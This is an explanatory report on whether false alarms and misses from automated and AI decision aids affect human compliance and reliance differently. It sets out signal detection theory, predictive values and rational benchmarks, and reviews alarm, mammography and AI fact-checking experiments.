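# Do false positives and false negatives from an AI advisor affect human decisions differently?

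## What are the two kinds of error, and how is their effect on people measured?

Many automated systems help people decide by sorting cases into "yes" and "no". Cockpit collision warnings, hospital monitors and AI classifiers that read X-rays all work this way. The person deciding can follow the system's output or override it. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call any such system an aid. An aid can err by flagging a condition that is absent or by missing one that is present. Since at least the early 2000s, these researchers have asked whether the two errors affect people differently.

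The answer matters to designers because they can usually choose which error an aid will make more often. Wickens and Colcombe (2007) note in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* that designers typically set alarms to go off easily, on the assumption that a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. If false alarms also change how people respond to true ones, that choice does more harm than it seems to.

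### Four outcomes

An AI aid for breast-cancer screening can make two kinds of error. It can flag a healthy woman, which is a false positive, or false alarm, and may lead the radiologist to call her back for tests she does not need. It can also pass over a woman who has a tumour, which is a false negative, or miss, and may lead the radiologist to send her home. The aid is right when it flags a tumour that is there (a hit) or passes over a healthy woman (a correct rejection).

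Suppose the aid reads the mammograms of 1,000 women, 100 of whom have cancer. That share is far larger than in real screening, but it makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

| | Aid outputs "yes" | Aid outputs "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer present | 84 hits | 16 misses | 100 |
| Cancer absent | 143 false alarms | 757 correct rejections | 900 |

The rows give the aid's hit rate, 84% (84 out of 100), and its false-alarm rate, 16% (143 out of 900). The radiologist knows only the aid's output, not which row her patient belongs to, so she needs the columns. Of the 227 women the aid flags, 84 have cancer, so a "yes" is right 37% of the time, which is the positive predictive value (PPV). Of the 773 it does not flag, 757 are healthy, which gives a negative predictive value (NPV) of 98%.

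Both values depend on the base rate, or prevalence, which is the share of cases in which the condition is present. With H for the hit rate, F for the false-alarm rate and b for the base rate, Bayes's theorem gives:

PPV = H·b / [H·b + F·(1 − b)]

NPV = (1 − F)·(1 − b) / [(1 − F)·(1 − b) + (1 − H)·b]

Here the base rate, b, is 10%. If b were 50% and the aid stayed the same, the PPV would rise from 37% to 84% and the NPV would fall from 98% to 84%. The same aid's positive and negative results can therefore differ substantially in reliability between a laboratory and a clinic if the base rates differ.

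Wickens and Colcombe mention air traffic control systems in which well over half of the alarms may be false. That figure is a share of alarms (one minus the PPV). It is often confused with the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless events that trigger an alarm. Where real conflicts are rare, a system can have a low false-alarm rate even if most of its alarms are false.

### Trading one error for the other

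Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, is a standard mathematical description of the trade-off between the two errors. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives its formulas. In this theory, every case produces a score, such as a number for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and the answer is "yes" whenever the score exceeds a threshold. The scores of sick and healthy patients form two overlapping bell curves, so no threshold separates the two groups perfectly.

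In Stanislaw and Todorov's worked example, cases without the condition score 0 on average and cases with it score 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold sits at 0.5. That leaves 93.32% of the upper curve above the threshold (the hit rate) and 30.85% of the lower curve (the false-alarm rate). Two numbers then describe the performance:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. Here z(.9332) is 1.5 and z(.3085) is −0.5, so d′ is 2.0 and c is −0.5. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the averages of the two curves, and it measures how well a person or system tells the two kinds of case apart. (Doctors often use "sensitivity" to mean the hit rate alone.) The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the curves. It is negative when the person or system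 leans toward answering "yes" and positive when they lean toward "no".

Sliding the threshold changes c and leaves d′ alone. Applied to the 1,000 women, with d′ at 2.0 throughout:

| Threshold | c | Misses | False alarms | PPV | NPV | Cases right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.5 | 7 | 278 | 25% | 99% | 715 |
| Middle | 0 | 16 | 143 | 37% | 98% | 841 |
| High | +0.5 | 31 | 60 | 53% | 96% | 909 |

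Moving from the middle threshold to the low one prevents a miss for 9 women but causes a false alarm for 135 others. Only a better aid, with a larger d′, could reduce both errors together. Separating d′ cleanly from c assumes that both curves are normal and have the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that yes/no answers alone are not enough to test either assumption.

The last column can mislead anyone comparing aids. The high threshold gets the most cases right only because most of the women are healthy; an aid that never flagged anyone would get 900 right. Two aids with equal sensitivity can differ in accuracy. Their accuracy is equal when half of the cases have the condition and their thresholds lie equally far on either side of the midpoint.

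Researchers usually compare a false-alarm-prone aid, whose errors are all or mostly false alarms, with a miss-prone aid of the same overall accuracy. Wickens and Colcombe made a similar comparison with student pilots, using an alert for aircraft on a collision course. Across 46 real conflicts and 34 harmless passes, the alert missed 10 conflicts and raised 10 false alarms at its higher threshold. At the lower threshold, it missed 4 and raised 16. It was right 60 times out of 80 at both thresholds. Sensitivity was also similar. They report a d′ of 1.33 for the higher threshold, and the counts give about 1.4 for the lower one.

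### What people do with the advice

Like the aid, the person using it has a hit rate, a false-alarm rate, a d′ and a c, and the person's measures may change when the aid is available.

The basic terms for that change come from *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004), which distinguished two responses to a warning system, compliance and reliance. Compliance means acting as if the condition is present when the aid's output is "yes". Reliance means acting as if the condition is absent when the output is "no" or the aid is silent. A radiologist complies when she calls back a flagged patient, and relies on the aid when she sends a patient home because it did not flag them.

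The words "because she was not flagged" raise a problem of measurement. The radiologist might have sent the woman home anyway, and a plain count of agreements would credit the aid with decisions it never influenced. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), therefore had participants do part of the task with no aid at all and measured how far the aid's output shifted their criterion from that baseline:

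Compliance = c(no aid) − c(after a "yes")

Reliance = c(after a "no") − c(no aid)

If a person's criterion is 0.1 unaided, −0.6 after a "yes" from the AI and 0.3 after a "no", their compliance is 0.7 (the drop from 0.1 to −0.6) and their reliance is 0.2 (the rise from 0.1 to 0.3). Zero for either measure would mean that the AI's output did not change how readily the person answered "yes".

Researchers can also measure reliance through performance on a second task. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had students follow a moving target with a joystick while an alarm helped them watch a gauge for failures. A student who does not trust the alarm's silence keeps checking the gauge and so tracks the target less accurately. The experimenters therefore measured tracking in the part of each trial before any failure or alarm. This measure is indirect,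 but it can detect an effect that final yes/no decisions may not show. A person may catch every failure the alarm misses but have less attention left for tracking.

Compliance and reliance are both sensible when the aid is good, but they become mistakes when its advice is wrong. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice even though better evidence contradicts it. An error of omission is failing to act because the aid gave no prompt, even though other signs of the problem were available. According to Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, undue compliance leads to errors of commission and undue reliance leads to errors of omission.

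An aid's errors can also do harm in ways that pairing does not cover. A pilot who ignores a true alarm after a string of false ones makes an error even though the aid is right. Alberdi and colleagues describe another case, in which a radiologist spends so long working out why the computer marked harmless spots that she never finishes searching the image. She may then overlook a tumour without having followed any advice. Counting only the cases in which people follow wrong advice would miss both kinds of error.

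Many researchers use "reliance" for following advice in general. Alberdi and colleagues refer to "reliance in its generic sense", meaning use of the automation. Cao and Huang, in *Understanding User Reliance on AI in Assisted Decision-Making*, relate it to how often people agree with an AI's suggestion and how long they look at it. For Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RelEYEance*, appropriate reliance is a balance between deciding fast and verifying what the AI suggests. These uses are reasonable, but they don't separate following a "yes" from following a "no". If a study finds that "errors reduced reliance" in this broad sense, we can't tell which of the two responses changed. Comparing the two errors requires Meyer's narrow sense, so this report uses "reliance" only in that sense and otherwise says "following the advice".

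### Three forms of advice

How a miss looks to the person depends on how the aid presents its output.

An alarm that is silent by default gives no signal when it misses a failure. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, a synthesized voice spoke a single word when the alarm detected a failure. If it missed one, the student heard nothing, just as when there was no failure. A person can discover a miss only if they are already looking at the gauge or learn the outcome afterwards. A false alarm interrupts whatever the person is doing and gives them a reason to check.

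Other aids label every case. Wiczorek and colleagues showed participants a cue before each image, red for "threat" or green for "no threat". A miss here is a green cue before an image that contains a threat, so participants see an explicit wrong label, as they do with a false alarm. They learned after every trial whether their own decision had been correct, so they could work out when the cue had been wrong. Many AI classifiers that print a verdict beside each case are aids of this kind.

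Other aids mark parts of an image. The mammography tools that Alberdi and colleagues studied highlight areas that may contain a cancer and leave the decision about the patient to the radiologist. A miss is then a cancer left unmarked, even if the image has marks elsewhere. The aid can make both errors on the same patient, by highlighting harmless tissue on the left and leaving a tumour on the right unmarked. Whether that patient counts as flagged depends on whether the researcher counts images or locations.

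The absence of a mark is also ambiguous. The designers of these mammography tools intended the marks only as alerts. If a radiologist had already decided to call a patient back, the rules forbade her to change her mind because no mark appeared. Officially, then, an unmarked area was not a "no", though a radiologist could still treat it as one. Some aids mix the forms. *Exploring Individual Differences in Reliance on AI-Assisted Visual Search* (Bancilhon, Siqi-Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes AI cues that may indicate that a target is present, where it is, or both.

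An experiment with a silent alarm and an experiment with labels can produce different results about the two errors, and both results can be correct, because a miss is harder to notice when an alarm stays silent than when a label is wrongly green.

### Four questions in one

"Do the two errors affect people differently?" is really four questions, and each needs its own measurement.

1. Do people follow one kind of wrong advice more than the other? To find out, a researcher compares how often people act on false alarms with how often they let misses stand, each set against what people decide on the same cases without an aid.
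2. Does one kind of error change how people treat later advice that is correct? The evidence here is the response to the next true alarm, or the amount of checking during the next justified silence.
3. Do people notice one kind less? This is a matter of salience, meaning how easily a person can tell that the aid has erred, and it varies with the form of the advice.
4. Does one kind lower trust more? Trust here is stated confidence, which researchers measure by questionnaire. It needs to stay apart from behaviour, since Alberdi and colleagues report that a computer's influence on radiologists' errors could coexist with the radiologists' professed mistrust of it.

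The answers to these two questions can easily differ. Suppose a security screener never discovers the weapons her aid has missed. She follows the aid each time it misses one, and her trust stays intact because she doesn't know anything has gone wrong. Now suppose she opens every flagged bag and finds most of them harmless. She corrects the false alarms on the spot, so hardly any become her own errors, but by the end of the week she may be slower to open a flagged bag that does contain a weapon. In this example, misses lead her to make more errors at the time, while false alarms do more to change how she responds to later advice.

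## How should a rational user respond to each kind of error?

A baggage screener who becomes slower to open flagged bags after a run of false alarms may be making a mistake, or she may be behaving sensibly because the aid's alarms are often wrong. To tell which, researchers need to compare her behavior with what someone would do if they knew how often the aid makes each kind of error and wanted the best outcome.

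Meyer worked out the core of that benchmark in 2004. As Wiczorek and colleagues summarise his analysis, compliance should depend only on positive predictive value and reliance only on negative predictive value. Once the aid has output "yes", the reliability of a "no" is irrelevant to the user's decision, and the reverse holds when the aid is silent.

False alarms lower the PPV and misses lower the NPV. A rational user of an aid prone to false alarms becomes less ready to act on an alarm but still relies on the aid when there is no alarm. If the aid is prone to misses, she keeps acting on alarms but checks more when there is none. Because a rational user would respond differently to the two errors, a difference in behaviour does not by itself show bias. A bias would be a response larger or smaller than the predictive values justify, or a spillover from one response to the other, such as the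 drop in reliance that Wiczorek and colleagues observed when the PPV was low.

Each kind of error mainly affects one predictive value, but it can also affect the other. The mammography aid described earlier had 84 hits and 143 false alarms, for a PPV of 37%. If it missed 40 cancers instead of 16 and raised the same number of false alarms, only 60 of its 203 flags would be right, and the PPV would fall to 30%. The extra misses would give a rational radiologist a reason to comply less. An experimenter who wants to separate the two effects has to use aids that make only one kind of error, or hold one predictive value fixed while changing the other.

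### Equal accuracy, unequal reasons for doubt

Suppose two aids each sort 1,000 cases and make 80 errors, so both are 92% accurate. One makes only false alarms and the other makes only misses. The table shows how often each aid's positive and negative answers are right when 500 of the cases have the condition and when 100 do.

| | 500 cases with the condition | 100 cases with the condition |
|---|---|---|
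| False-alarm-prone aid, "yes" | 500 of 580 (86%) | 100 of 180 (56%) |
| False-alarm-prone aid, "no" | 420 of 420 (100%) | 820 of 820 (100%) |
| Miss-prone aid, "yes" | 420 of 420 (100%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| Miss-prone aid, "no" | 500 of 580 (86%) | 900 of 980 (92%) |

With 500 true cases, one aid's "yes" has the same predictive value as the other aid's "no". If people still doubted the "yes" more, predictive values could not explain it.

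With 100 true cases, the two kinds of error no longer have equal effects, although each aid still makes 80 errors. The aid that gives false alarms has 100 hits and 80 false alarms, so its "yes" is right only 56% of the time. The aid that misses cases has 900 correct rejections and 80 misses, so its "no" is still right 92% of the time. If an experimenter matched these aids for accuracy and found that false alarms damaged compliance more than misses damaged reliance, the experimenter would learn nothing from this about human psychology, because a rational user would show the same difference.

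However, the 92% figure makes the miss-prone aid look more useful than it is. The aid finds only 20 of the 100 true cases, and its "no" raises the probability that the condition is absent by less than two percentage points, from 90%. A "yes" from the false-alarm-prone aid is wrong much more often than that "no", but it is much more informative because it raises the probability of the condition from 10% to 56%.

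Because the number of errors is kept at 80, the two columns describe different aids. If the aids on the left kept their hit and false-alarm rates when the condition became rare, the gap would be even wider. A "yes" from the false-alarm-prone aid would be right only 41% of the time, while a "no" from the miss-prone aid would be right 98% of the time.

### What each error costs

A predictive value gives the user a probability but does not settle what she should do. That depends on what her own errors cost. Let p be the probability that the condition is present, C(FP) the cost of acting when it is absent, and C(FN) the cost of not acting when it is present. If correct decisions cost nothing, acting costs (1 − p)·C(FP) on average and not acting costs p·C(FN). Acting is cheaper when

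p > C(FP) / [C(FP) + C(FN)]

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, a rational user should act when the probability of a real problem is above 50%. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, that threshold falls to 1/11, or about 9.1%.

When a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, whether the user should accept the miss-prone aid's "no" depends on how common the condition is. With 100 true cases, the condition is present in 80 of the 980 cases that receive a "no", or 8.2%. This is below the threshold for overriding the aid, so the user should accept the "no". With 500 true cases, it is present in 80 of 580, or 13.8%, so she should override it. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 10, accepting every "no" gives a total harm of 800 in both settings. Acting despite every "no" gives 900 when the condition is rare and 500 when it is common.

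A user who overrides every "no" and follows every "yes" acts on all 1,000 cases. So when the condition is common, this aid is useless to someone with no other information, even though it is 92% accurate.

The user should comply every time the false-alarm-prone aid raises an alarm. Even if its alarms are right only 56% of the time, that is far above the 9.1% threshold. Following this aid leads to a total loss of 80, a tenth of the loss from following the equally accurate miss-prone aid. Ignoring its alarms would be right only if a false alarm were more than 1.25 times as bad as a miss. So even if a screener is correct that flagged bags usually contain nothing, that alone doesn't make it rational to stop opening them.

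Under the rule so far, a user should comply with every alarm until false alarms push the PPV below the threshold, and then comply with none. People seldom behave like that, and they usually shouldn't, because they can look at the case themselves.

### Adding the user's own evidence

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, give the standard rule for combining the two sources. It uses odds, meaning the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

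odds after both = odds after the aid's output × [P(evidence | present) / P(evidence | absent)]

The fraction in brackets, the likelihood ratio, measures how much better the user's own evidence fits a case with the condition than one without it. The 9.1% bar is equivalent to odds of 1 to 10. When the condition is rare, the miss-prone aid's "no" leaves odds of 80 to 900, just under the bar. The user should then act on even a faint suspicion, since her evidence only has to favour the condition by more than 1.125 to 1. When the condition is common, the odds after a "no" are 80 to 500, and she should act unless her evidence is against the condition by at least 1.6 to 1. A "yes" from the false-alarm-prone aid in the rare setting is much harder to overturn. She should comply unless her evidence against the condition is stronger than 12.5 to 1.

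When a rational user has other evidence of varying strength, their response to errors is gradual. Each extra false alarm lowers the PPV a little, so slightly weaker contrary evidence is enough to overrule a "yes" from the advisor.

The same reasoning gives a target for the measures of compliance and reliance that Wiczorek and colleagues used, which record how far the aid's output shifts a person's criterion. A "yes" multiplies the odds by the aid's hit rate divided by its false-alarm rate, H/F. If the user's evidence follows the two bell curves of signal detection theory, with an unaided sensitivity of d′, the shifts should be:

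rational compliance = ln(H/F) / d′

rational reliance = ln[(1 − F)/(1 − H)] / d′

Costs and the base rate cancel out because they move the aided and unaided criteria by the same amount. At a fixed base rate, H/F and the PPV rise and fall together, so this agrees with Meyer's result.

The low-threshold aid in Stanislaw and Todorov's example has a hit rate of 93% and a false-alarm rate of 31%. A user whose own d′ is 1 should show a compliance of 1.1 and a reliance of 2.3 with this aid. With an aid that has the mirror-image high threshold, the two values should swap. Both values should be half as large for a user with a d′ of 2, because she has better evidence of her own. Researchers who find less compliance with the aid that raises more false alarms need to compare the size of the drop with targets like these before calling it excessive.

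### When the user and the aid share evidence

Multiplying the odds is correct only if the two sources err independently among cases with the same true answer, and often they don't. A radiologist and an AI may both miss a tumour because the same dense tissue hides it, in which case the AI's "no" adds little evidence to hers.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models how a person should combine their own evidence with an AI's when the two overlap. The model treats evidence as a collection of separate cues, where λ is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. It converts each side's evidence into a log-odds score, and the person decides using a weighted sum of the two scores. When the person and the AI are equally capable and the base rate is 50%, the best weight on each score is 1/(1 + λ). With no overlap, both weights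 are 1, which is the same as multiplying the odds. With half of the cues shared, both weights drop to two thirds.

Suppose an inspector checks parts, half of which are faulty. Her examination favours "sound" by 5 to 1, and so does the AI's. If the evidence is independent, the combined odds are 25 to 1 and the chance of a fault is 3.8%. If she has already used half of the AI's cues, the correct odds are about 8.5 to 1 and the chance of a fault is 10.5%. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, she should pass the part when the evidence is independent and reject it when the cues overlap.

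Treating shared evidence as independent is called correlation neglect. It makes a person too confident in whichever answer they and the AI agree on, but overconfidence in one answer need not be as harmful as overconfidence in the other. If both had favoured "faulty" by 5 to 1, the inspector would have rejected the part whether or not she allowed for the overlap. When a low probability of "yes" is enough to justify acting, double-counting does most of its harm when the person and the AI both wrongly favour "no".

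In the model, an AI can make a person less accurate than she would be alone. If she ignores the overlap between their cues and gives the AI full weight, this happens when more than half of the AI's cues are shared and the AI is weak enough. At 90% overlap, the AI makes her less accurate if its capability, the model's measure of how informative its evidence is, is below 80% of hers. If she gives the AI half weight, that threshold drops to 60%. Discounting advice too heavily can therefore protect someone who ignores the overlap.

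### How far do people depart from the benchmark?

A user can respond correctly to a predictive value only if she knows roughly what it is. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) recall a well-known example from breast-cancer screening. With a base rate of 1%, a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, only about 7% of women who test positive have cancer. People, including physicians, often mistake the hit rate for this figure. That error would lead them to comply with a "yes" far more readily than they should.

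The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues removed this difficulty by giving people the probability directly. In July 2024, 1,501 online participants each judged whether 30 statements from a Wikipedia-based database were true. They saw a probability that each statement was true displayed beside it. The researchers had derived these probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4o and adjusted them so that, for example, 70% of the statements marked 70% were true. Participants could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct classification.

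Participants were right 73.5% of the time, about the same as if they had always followed the AI (73.3%). Their own evidence helped when the AI put the probability near 50%, where they were right on about 62% of the statements. But when the AI put it below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had followed the AI. A rational user can't do worse than the AI, because she can always set her own evidence aside.

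Agarwal and colleagues estimated that a fully rational user would have been 2.2 percentage points more accurate than participants were, mainly because participants were overconfident. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they rated as certainly true, 16% were false. Correcting participants' overconfidence in their own evidence would have improved accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their underweighting of the AI would have improved it by 0.1. The split between these two causes depends on a model in which all participants combine evidence by the same rule, but the 2.2-point shortfall comes directly from the data.

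GPT-4o was a leading model when the experiment ran. The August 2026 version of the paper combines the 2024 participants' response pattern with the assessments of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search. The AI alone was right on 86.4% of a sample of the statements. The researchers predict, without having tested new participants, that people shown its assessments would be right on 83.0%. This suggests that people with the same habits would fall further short of the AI's accuracy as the aid improves.

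Some of Agarwal and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of how much participants resisted "true" and "false", though the study did not test for a difference. In one condition of a second stage, participants saw only one of three probabilities, 24%, 57% or 81%. Following the AI would have made them right on 76% of the statements marked 24% and 81% of those marked 81%. They were right on about 73% and 78%, about three points lower in each case.

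The effort data are less even across the two answers. Seeing an AI probability below 25% reduced the accuracy of participants' own evidence by an estimated 2.7 points, against 0.3 points for probabilities above 75%. With standard errors of 1.3 and 0.4 points, the gap could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that it may arise because confident "false" assessments were rare. Neither answer clearly corresponds to an alarm, since a fact-checker looking for falsehoods might treat "false" as the "yes", and both kinds of mistake cost participants the same 35 cents.

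Kong and colleagues report a much larger departure from rational behaviour. They analysed ChatBench, a dataset in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then after a conversation with either GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Across 2,199 pairs of answers, accuracy rose from 61% to 82% with the AI's help. Yet they estimated from a model that the workers gave the AI's evidence only 0.285 of the weight a rational user would.

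That figure needs caution because some of the apparent undertrust may reflect missing information. To measure the strength of the AI's evidence, the researchers used its accuracy on the same question over about 50 separate runs. For 62% of the observations, the AI was right every time or wrong every time, which the analysis treats as odds of 199 to 1. The workers saw only one conversation, and someone who reads a single answer has no reason to treat it as near-certain.

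A second calculation supports the same conclusion for GPT-4o but not for the weaker model. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that used the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on the question to choose between their answers. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the workers, and would have raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. With Llama-3.1-8b, the rule was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the workers. The workers could read the AI's reasoning, which probably helped them catch some of its errors.

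This analysis does not distinguish a "yes" from a "no", because the questions had four options and the researchers recorded only whether the chosen one was right. The model also gives the AI's evidence the same weight whichever way it points, so it cannot describe a person who discounts an alarm more than the absence of one. Detecting such a person would require a task in which a condition may be present or absent, a separate weight for each of the AI's answers, and a comparison of both weights with what the AI's predictive values justify.

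## In alarm experiments, do false alarms do more harm than misses?

Alarm experiments come close to that design, because researchers can record separately how people respond when an alarm sounds and when it stays silent. These experiments led to the well-known claim that false alarms do more harm than misses because they make people trust the alarm less in both cases. There is good evidence that false alarms reduce trust in the alarm when it sounds, but much weaker evidence that they also reduce trust when it is silent.

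### The cry-wolf effect

The "cry-wolf effect" means that after many false alarms, people respond late to true ones or not at all. Researchers took the name from work by Breznitz in the early 1980s. In Meyer's terms, false alarms lower compliance.

Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance on an Automated Aid*, reviewed the early experiments and pointed out two limits. Many tested only false alarms, on the grounds that these are more common than misses in practice, so those experiments could not show which error was worse. Most also gave participants no way to check whether an alarm was true, so anyone who doubted it could only ignore it. In the studies where participants could check, they seldom ignored alarms and instead spent more time and effort looking at other sources of information. False alarms can therefore take up time and attention even when nobody misses an emergency.

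The few early studies that compared the two errors were mostly driving simulations, and their results conflicted. As Sanchez recounts, Cotte, Meyer and Coughlin found in 2001 that people drove faster with a collision alarm prone to false alarms than with one prone to misses. That makes sense if the drivers expected the alarm to sound for every obstacle. But in 2004 Maltz and Shinar found that false alarms made drivers slow down unnecessarily, while misses had no significant effect. In a study from 2000, Lehto and colleagues paid drivers for overtaking safely and fined them for unsafe attempts and missed chances. Drivers earned less with an aid that raised many false alarms than with one that raised none. However, the aid with false alarms was about 70% accurate and the other about 90%, so the difference in earnings may have come from accuracy alone.

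### Simulated drone flights

In 2003, Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens of the University of Illinois began comparing the effects of false alarms and misses in simulated drone flights. Participants steered the drone, searched the ground for targets and watched gauges for system failures, which an alarm helped them detect. In the 2003 study, as Sanchez describes it, one group's alarm erred only by giving false alarms and another's only by missing failures. Both alarms were 67% accurate. The group with false alarms detected fewer failures than the group with misses or a group with no alarm. The group with misses did worse at finding targets, presumably because they kept checking the gauges.

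The results so far fit Meyer's analysis of where each type of error does harm. But in a 2006 article, Dixon and Wickens reported that more misses affected only reliance, while more false alarms appeared to affect both compliance and reliance. Dixon and colleagues later acknowledged that the evidence for this was weak, because the measures of the other tasks were insensitive and the study had low statistical power.

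Eye movements gave a more direct measure of attention. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), 39 student pilots flew similar missions, during which ten system failures occurred. One group's alarm missed one failure and raised three false alarms, while another's missed three failures and raised one false alarm. The remaining pilots had a perfect alarm or no alarm. "Busy" in the table means a failure occurred while the pilot was inspecting a target.

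| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Time to respond when busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time until first look at the gauges when busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Share of quiet periods spent looking at the gauges | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Ground targets found in quiet periods | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

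The cry-wolf effect was large. Busy pilots whose alarm was prone to false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after it sounded, almost as long as pilots with no alarm took to look after a failure. They then studied the gauges for about seven seconds before responding, whereas pilots with the perfect alarm responded almost at once. These delays occurred only when pilots were busy; at other times, every group detected every failure.

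After an alarm, pilots with the miss-prone alarm looked at the gauges as promptly as pilots with the perfect one. When the alarm was silent, they spent more time looking at the gauges than pilots who had no alarm. They also found the fewest ground targets, although the differences between groups on that measure were only marginally significant (p = .10).

Surprisingly, while their alarm was silent, pilots with the false-alarm-prone alarm looked at the gauges about twice as much as pilots with the perfect alarm did. Wickens and colleagues suggested that false alarms had made pilots distrust the alarm in general. A simpler explanation is that this alarm had also missed one failure in ten, and the experimenters had told pilots that it was imperfect. A rational pilot would check the gauges more often when this alarm was silent than when a perfect one was, even if it had never raised a false alarm.

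### The 2007 experiment

Dixon and colleagues designed their next experiment to remove these weaknesses. They described it in a 2006 technical report and published it in *Human Factors* in 2007. Each imperfect aid made only one kind of error, and made it 32 times instead of three. The joystick task measured attention continuously, whereas the drone studies had only a handful of targets to count.

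The 32 students were split into four groups of eight, which had either no aid, a perfect aid, a false-alarm-prone aid or a miss-prone aid. Each student completed 80 scored trials of 30 seconds, half of which contained a failure. The gauge was deliberately hard to read. The range changed on every trial, and on one trial a student might have to judge whether the reading had left the range of 5,500 plus or minus 800. At the end of each trial, the screen flashed green or red to show whether the student had responded correctly.

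The false-alarm-prone aid sounded for all 40 failures and on 32 of the 40 normal trials. The miss-prone aid sounded for 8 of the 40 failures and never on a normal trial. Each aid was right on 48 of the 80 trials, or 60%.

Failures occurred on half of the trials, so the two aids had the same predictive values with alarms and silence swapped. An alarm from the false-alarm-prone aid was right 40 times out of 72 (56%), and so was silence from the miss-prone aid. The experimenters also told students which kind of error to expect, so predictive values cannot explain an asymmetry in the results.

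| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to failures (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time to failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Agreement with correct alarms | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Agreement with correct silence | – | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Agreement with false alarms | – | – | 35% | – |
| Agreement with misses | – | – | – | 5% |
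| Tracking error, as reported | 98 | 131 | 243 | 182 |

On the gauge task, false alarms did more harm than misses. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid had lower sensitivity (d′) than those with the miss-prone aid and took about twice as long to respond, and both differences were statistically significant. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid also did worse than students with no aid, while those with the miss-prone aid did not differ significantly from unaided students on either measure.

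Misses did not affect compliance. On trials with a true alarm, students responded in 0.37 seconds with the miss-prone aid and 0.41 seconds with the perfect one, but took 1.69 seconds with the false-alarm-prone aid. They still agreed with 93% of that aid's true alarms, so Dixon and colleagues inferred that the students were double-checking the gauge before responding.

That checking was not very effective. Students accepted 35% of the false alarms but let only 5% of the misses stand. An unaided student with a d′ of 3.03 and no leaning toward either answer would make about 6.5% errors of each kind, so the false alarms led to many extra errors and the misses to hardly any. The 93% and 35% agreement rates imply a d′ of only about 1.9 on trials with an alarm, although these students saw the same kind of gauge as the unaided group. This figure is rough because it comes from group averages, but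 it suggests that the alarms made students worse at reading the gauge as well as slower to respond.

### Did false alarms also damage reliance?

Dixon and colleagues measured reliance by how well students tracked a target before any failure or alarm. The aid prone to false alarms never missed a failure, so students who had it could ignore the gauge until the alarm sounded. If they tracked the target worse than students with a perfect aid, they were probably watching the gauge anyway.

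Tracking error was 243 with the false-alarm-prone aid, well above that with the perfect aid. The researchers found the same pattern in trials without any failure or alarm. They concluded that false alarms had damaged both reliance and compliance, whereas misses had damaged only reliance.

Two of the tracking figures in the technical report are doubtful. It gives a mean error of 98 without an aid and 131 with the perfect aid. A higher error means worse tracking, yet the report describes the perfect aid as a possible improvement. Perhaps someone swapped the two means. The conclusion about false alarms doesn't depend on this, because 243 is far above both.

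The tracking results give less support to the conclusion that false alarms did more harm overall. The difference between 243 for the false-alarm-prone group and 182 for the miss-prone group was not significant, and a 95% confidence interval calculated from the reported test runs from about 39 points in favour of the false-alarm-prone aid to 161 points against it. The researchers had also excluded one student from the miss-prone group for unusually poor tracking, and keeping that student would have raised the 182 and narrowed the gap. The tracking results therefore don't show which error took more attention, and the case for greater overall harm depends on the gauge task.

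Dixon and colleagues offered three other possible explanations for their finding that false alarms reduced reliance. One is that frequent alerts may disrupt tracking whether or not they are true. The false-alarm-prone aid gave alerts on 72 trials, the perfect aid on 40 and the miss-prone aid on 8. An experiment could test this explanation by giving the groups equal numbers of alerts.

Another possible explanation is that students looked at the gauge early to prepare for the next alarm. The researchers doubted this because students with the false-alarm-prone aid responded more slowly, not faster, but they might have been slower still without preparing. An alarm came on nine trials out of ten and was wrong almost half of the time, so these students knew they would soon have to judge one. The safe range was on the screen from the start of the trial, so it would have been sensible to work it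 out in advance. A student who did this would track the target worse during the silence even if she did not doubt the silence. The same is true of trials on which no alarm came, since she could not know in advance that none would.

Their remaining explanation is salience. False alarms are easier to notice than misses, and often annoying, so they may do more to convince people that the aid is generally unreliable. But students in this experiment caught 95% of the failures that the aid missed, so they must have been aware of its misses. If salience was the reason, hearing a voice announce a nonexistent failure must have made a stronger impression on them than finding a failure the aid hadn't announced.

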